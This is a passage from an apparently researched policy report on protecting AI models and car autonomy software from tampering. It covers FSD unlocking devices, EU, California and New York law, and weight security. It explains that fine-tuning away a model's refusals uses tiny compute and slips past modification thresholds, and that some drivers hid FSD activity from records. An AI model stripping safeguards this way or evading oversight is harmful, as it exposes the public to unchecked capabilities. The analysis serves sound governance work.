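Some people bypass a car's safeguards without breaking into its computer. In the 2010s, Tesla's cars checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing their hands on the steering wheel. A product called Autopilot Buddy attached to the wheel and imitated a driver's hands. In June 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration called it unsafe and ordered its maker to stop selling it in the United States. Secure boot doesn't prevent this kind of bypass, because the car is still running the software that Tesla signed.

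More recent devices unlock FSD in countries that have not approved it. This is possible because Tesla installs the same computer everywhere and disables the function by region. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) reports that the devices typically cost about €500, plug into the car's internal network and send it false approvals. It also says, without giving a source, that more than 100,000 owners in China had reportedly installed such modifications.

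South Korean police identified 80 drivers suspected of unlocking FSD and seized 21 devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. The law bans unauthorised software changes that could affect a vehicle's safety, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison or a fine of about $15,000. Members of the group had allegedly exchanged advice on preventing the car from recording that FSD had been active, which could mislead the police, Tesla and crash investigators. SlashGear's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* says that police arrested all 80, but other reports describe them only as identified or under investigation.

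Police said they had confirmed safety risks, including that FSD might misjudge driving conditions. Yet Korean law allows FSD in Teslas built in the United States, because a trade agreement exempts them from local certification. The exemption does not cover cars from Tesla's Shanghai factory. UA.News' *Seoul police investigate 80 Tesla drivers over FSD unlocking* cites one count in which about 21 per cent of the country's Teslas could legally use FSD, and a government count that implies about 2 per cent. Some owners may reasonably wonder why a neighbour's car can drive itself when theirs cannot, but their certainty that it is safe doesn't replace a test, because other people on the road share the risk.

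In April 2026 Tesla began detecting the devices and remotely switching off FSD in cars that had them. It told owners, "Your vehicle has detected an unauthorized third-party device." Switching off FSD remotely is much faster than a police investigation and can reach cars in many countries at once. However, Teslarati reports that some owners who had paid for FSD lost it permanently without a refund. An owner with a harmless accessory could also lose FSD if Tesla mistook the accessory for one of these devices.

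| Control | What it helps prevent | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed updates | Running altered software | A hardware attack like the Berlin team's, or a device that deceives the approved software |
| Encrypted storage | Reading the code, data and weights | Extraction of the keys |
| Tamper detection | Unnoticed changes | A device that hides its activity |
| Remote deactivation | Continued use of an unlocked function | A car that stays offline |

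### Repair, research and the right to look inside

The same protections also keep out people with good reasons to inspect the system. The Berlin team pointed out that Autopilot's security prevents others from obtaining camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes. Independent researchers with access can also look for privacy violations or for misleading images that might fool the driving model. The team's earlier attack on another Tesla computer could have made it easier for independent workshops to do repairs, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*. It could also have let owners unlock functions they had not paid for.

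American law recognises some of these reasons. The DMCA, the law behind Anthropic's takedown notice, also forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Since 2015 these have covered good-faith security research and the repair or lawful modification of vehicles. The exemptions protect the person who bypasses the lock, but not a company that sells tools for doing so, and they are no defence against vehicle safety laws.

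The exemptions also don't require manufacturers to help. Permission to bypass a digital lock is of little use to a small workshop without specialists in chip security. Researchers face a similar problem. Kühnapfel and colleagues warn that the opportunity for outside analysis is shrinking. If Tesla fixes the weakness they used, the fix will keep out both thieves and researchers who check the company's claims.

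Manufacturers could reduce this conflict by setting separate rules for reading what is on the computer and for changing it. Owners and crash investigators need to read recordings and fault reports, and workshops need to test and replace parts, but none of them needs to install different driving software. Tesla could share this information with them, with the owner's permission, and still block unsigned programs. It could also let selected researchers read the code, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for the program in an enclave.

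Letting people read the weights is harder, because anyone who can read them can copy them. For a driving model, the harm from a copy is mainly commercial, and Tesla could supply a computer that runs the model without revealing the weights, which would let researchers do much of their testing. Researchers should also be able to disable safeguards on such a computer when it is not connected to a car, since they need to try to defeat driver monitoring to find out how well it works.

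## Legal duties for those who hold or modify a model: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

A person who has a model's weights, or unlimited time with the machine that stores them, can usually get past its safeguards eventually. The law can respond by requiring developers to keep their systems secure, or by making whoever changes a system responsible for the result. The EU AI Act does both, while California's SB 53 concentrates on large developers. Neither does much about a stranger who downloads a published model and trains it to stop refusing requests.

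### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. Its main rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software for recruitment, policing or border control, and safety components in certain products. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, developers must also guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. The article sets no minimum level of protection, so the level required depends on the circumstances and the risks.

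This wording covers an outsider who breaks into a recruitment system to change applicants' scores. It less clearly covers an employee who edits a system prompt without permission, as xAI says happened with Grok, because an employee is not obviously a third party. It also doesn't apply directly to a Tesla, because the Act relies mainly on separate laws for cars, aircraft and trains, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

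Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this is partly to prevent theft and misuse.

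A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the term "adequate" more specific. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. According to press reports, security assessments put both companies at or just below SL3, so either could fall short of the goal.

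Under the code, the duty to secure a model's weights doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one people can already download. The duty also ends when the developer publishes the weights. Securing them after that would be pointless, but this means a developer can choose to end its duty.

In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not Article 55.

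| Rule | Application date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, including Articles 15 and 25 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, for models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55, for older models | 2 August 2027 |

Mayer Brown adds that high-risk systems already in use before the rules apply to them will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore put off a redesign that would make an old system safer, to avoid the duties it would trigger.

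### When a modifier becomes responsible

The EU AI Act calls the party that develops an AI system and puts it on the market the system's provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

If an employer buys recruitment software that sends every rejection to a human for review, removing that step would probably count as a substantial modification. The employer would then have to show that the altered system still met the Act's requirements. Article 25 does not cover someone who removes the refusals from an ordinary chatbot without giving it a high-risk purpose. The exact boundary is still unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office, the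 Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

The first provider has to help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty could conflict with keeping a model secure, because it gives another company a right to examine the model. But Article 25 protects trade secrets, and a developer could often provide a test interface instead of sharing the weights.

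Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not determine who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone modifies it. The European Commission filled this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

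The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has promised to review them as technology changes, though their web page showed no revision at the end of April 2026. In separate answers, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office explains that responsibility can also depend on who has operational control. For example, when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer may still count as the party that modified it because the developer controls the weights.

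### Half a million times below the threshold

For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out the corrections to the weights. The table applies the formula to a model with 70 billion parameters.

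| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of that | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning uses 1/500,000 of the threshold amount of computing. Because *P* is the same in every row, the test depends only on whether the new training data is more than a third as long as the original data. Even the longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with filtered training data used about 0.05 per cent as many tokens as the original training.

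A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute can use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even the lower threshold is about 8,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning in the example. Switching off a filter or rewriting a system prompt uses no training compute, so it meets neither threshold.

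The European Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The computing power used for a modification is a reasonable sign of major new abilities but a poor sign of lost safeguards, because removing a model's refusals mostly exposes abilities it already has.

The guidelines arguably cover such a modifier anyway. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, which a few minutes of fine-tuning could cause. But the Commission tells developers in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" a modification exceeds one third. A company that relied on this advice would have good reason to object if the Commission then applied a different test.

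The Commission's reasoning also suggests that the original developer should bear the risk of small changes. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how their changes will affect systemic risk. But any developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the model's refusals within days. It should therefore assess this risk before publication, as OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible.

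Lowering the threshold far enough to cover 10 million tokens would be a mistake, because it would impose paperwork on thousands of businesses that teach a model their product names or house style, while people who deliberately remove safeguards would ignore the requirements. A rule about what a system produces works better. The Omnibus bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent this. Providers must comply from 2 December 2026. The ban applies regardless of how much computing was used, so it can cover a seller who needed only an hour of fine-tuning.

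The one-third rule matters little for distillation, because a company that builds a new model is its provider from the start. When checking its model against the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the company does not have to count the computing used to train the teacher. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and stay below the threshold, although the Commission can still classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

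### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California first considered making developers responsible for what others did to their models. In *Politicians can't change math*, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, objected to SB 1047, a bill then before the state legislature (Howard, 2024). He said it would require developers to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability, even after someone had changed up to a quarter of its weights. He compared this to making a microwave manufacturer liable for ovens that customers had rebuilt. He argued that nobody could give such a guarantee for a published model, so the bill would leave AI in the hands of large companies that sell access to it. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses instead.

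A developer can estimate the worst case before it publishes a model, although Howard was right that it cannot guarantee how a modified version will behave. Regulating only use is also a weak remedy when one user could cause enormous harm before anyone finds out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. "Unreleased" most naturally means unpublished, which would include the weights of a model the public can use through an API.

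SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security, so a company could comply by publishing a framework with modest protections and following it. The framework still has some value, because the state can fine a company that breaks its commitments and outsiders can compare commitments across companies. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which helps because they are often the only people who know when a company breaks its rules. However, companies may leave out details to protect trade secrets or security, so readers may learn little from the public version about how well the weights are protected.

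SB 53 has a weaker definition of a reportable incident than the European Commission. Under SB 53, a developer must report unauthorised access to its model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or injury. Stealing a model and keeping it for later use would not trigger this provision. The Commission treats the theft of a systemic-risk model's weights as a serious incident in itself. The Commission's rule is better because authorities can do more to limit the damage before someone uses the stolen model.

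New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers, and required theft of the weights to be reported if it increased the risk of serious harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

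| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In effect from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

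For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. A fine of $1 million would hardly affect such a company's budget, so the American laws depend mainly on publicity and companies' fear of lawsuits. None of the three laws makes an ordinary person who fine-tunes a downloaded model responsible for the safeguards that the fine-tuning removes.

### The export rule that the US withdrew

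In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. Most companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, arguing that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with other countries.

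The rule would have controlled where developers and their partners could lawfully place copies. This could have kept weights out of poorly guarded foreign data centres, but thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. The rule also exempted published weights, so a developer could have avoided needing a licence by publishing its model. Officials cannot control the export of a file that is already on the internet, so the exemption was practical, but it meant the rule would have been strictest with companies that kept their models closed.

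Export law was still used after the general rule was withdrawn. In June 2026, for example, a letter about Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide. With a published rule, companies at least know in advance which models and countries it covers, and have time to prepare.

### Modifiers whom nobody can find

The EU's rules for general-purpose models also apply to providers outside Europe, but to enforce them the Commission has to know who the provider is. A person using a false name can upload an altered model from any country, and others can copy it before anyone complains. If that person is a hobbyist, they may not count as a provider under the Act, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

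The website that hosts the model is much easier to find. But the European Commission's examples treat the party that develops and uploads a model as its provider, not the website that hosts it. Other laws may require a host to remove illegal material. Requiring hosts to remove altered versions of the most dangerous models could make those versions harder for casual users to find, though it would not affect private copies. Such a rule would need an exception for researchers who study how safeguards fail, similar to the American exemptions for people who bypass digital locks in good faith.

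The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market. If the weights have already been published, a recall would stop official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

Some developers try to prevent harmful changes through their licences. A licence could forbid users to remove safeguards, but the developer would have to identify the person who broke it and sue in a country whose courts would enforce it. Someone who got the model's weights from a third party may never have accepted the terms. The developer could then claim copyright infringement, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, partly because copyright requires a human author, which also complicates claims over AI-written code.

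A European developer whose licence bans removing safeguards might also lose some legal advantages. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone modify the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines allow proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but do not make clear whether a licence may restrict modification by banning the removal of safeguards. The Commission should clarify this, because a developer of a small model should not face extra paperwork for telling users to keep the model's refusals.

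Contracts work better between companies that know each other. A developer that supplies weights to a hospital could require it to keep the filters, report major changes and allow an audit. If the hospital broke these terms, the developer would know whom to sue and could stop providing updates.

### Free speech and the publication of weights

American lawmakers who want to keep dangerous weights off the internet also have to consider the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. The argument rests partly on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court agreed that his software was speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished between source code,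 which people write and read, and object code, which gives instructions to a machine.

Weights are more like object code, since nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. But researchers do study weights to understand how models work, and publishing them can be part of a scientific argument. Mark and Scher acknowledge that *Bernstein* is not binding and that the question is still open. They favour restrictions on dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such restrictions, so a court may hear much stronger counterarguments than they present.

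Even if weights count as speech, they think the government could require approval before release, as long as the procedure has clear rules and safeguards for developers. A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It could therefore probably stop a company from posting a dangerous model more easily than it could stop a scientist from publishing a paper on how to remove refusals, even though that paper may be all an attacker needs if the model's weights are already public.

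Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency this power, and that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so an agency that took a year to write a rule could finish after the models it meant to regulate had become available.

### What makes security rules work

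Other industries have had to protect dangerous materials and private records for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American systems of security rules, including those for nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations. It found that effective systems need a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards that change what companies do. If any of these is weak, fewer organisations comply and more gaps remain.

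The nuclear and chemical industries illustrate two of these needs. American nuclear regulators regularly stage mock attacks on power plants to test whether the guards can stop intruders, as well as whether the plant has a security plan. Even good requirements are of little use if nobody has the power to check them. Inspections under the government's security programme for high-risk chemical plants stopped in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew the programme's legal authority.

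Judged by these four needs, the EU has a stronger system for powerful models than California. It has a dedicated office, large fines and the power to demand information and evaluate models. Its main weakness is the vague word "adequate", which the code only partly clarifies. California relies on companies' published promises, protection for whistleblowers and an attorney general who can sue, but it sets no minimum standard and does not require security inspections. According to CADE, the AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and intends to use its formal powers when these are insufficient. It is therefore unclear how strict the EU will be in practice.

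Mitch and colleagues also compare four ways in which the United States could govern the security of AI developers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
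| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about hypothetical systems, so they don't measure how much theft each would prevent, but they do make the choice clearer. Companies could choose whether to join the second and third systems, so strict requirements might drive them away. The compulsory system could include inspections, government attempts to break in, and the power to suspend a company's operations. It would cost the most, and the researchers warn that excessive demands could slow innovation and keep out small firms. They recommend matching the requirements to each developer's risks and resources.

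Compulsory standards seem justified for the few companies whose models could do great damage if stolen. RAND's SL3, which has a published list of controls, would be a sensible starting point. A university or start-up with a much less capable model should face far lighter rules. Government help would still be useful, particularly secret intelligence about attackers and help with vetting staff, which companies cannot get elsewhere.

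Inspections would give more people access to a developer's systems. An inspector who can read all the code and open the weights is as attractive a target for foreign spies as a senior engineer is. The law should therefore let inspectors watch the controls in operation, question staff and try to break in, but not take away copies of the model or a complete description of its defences.
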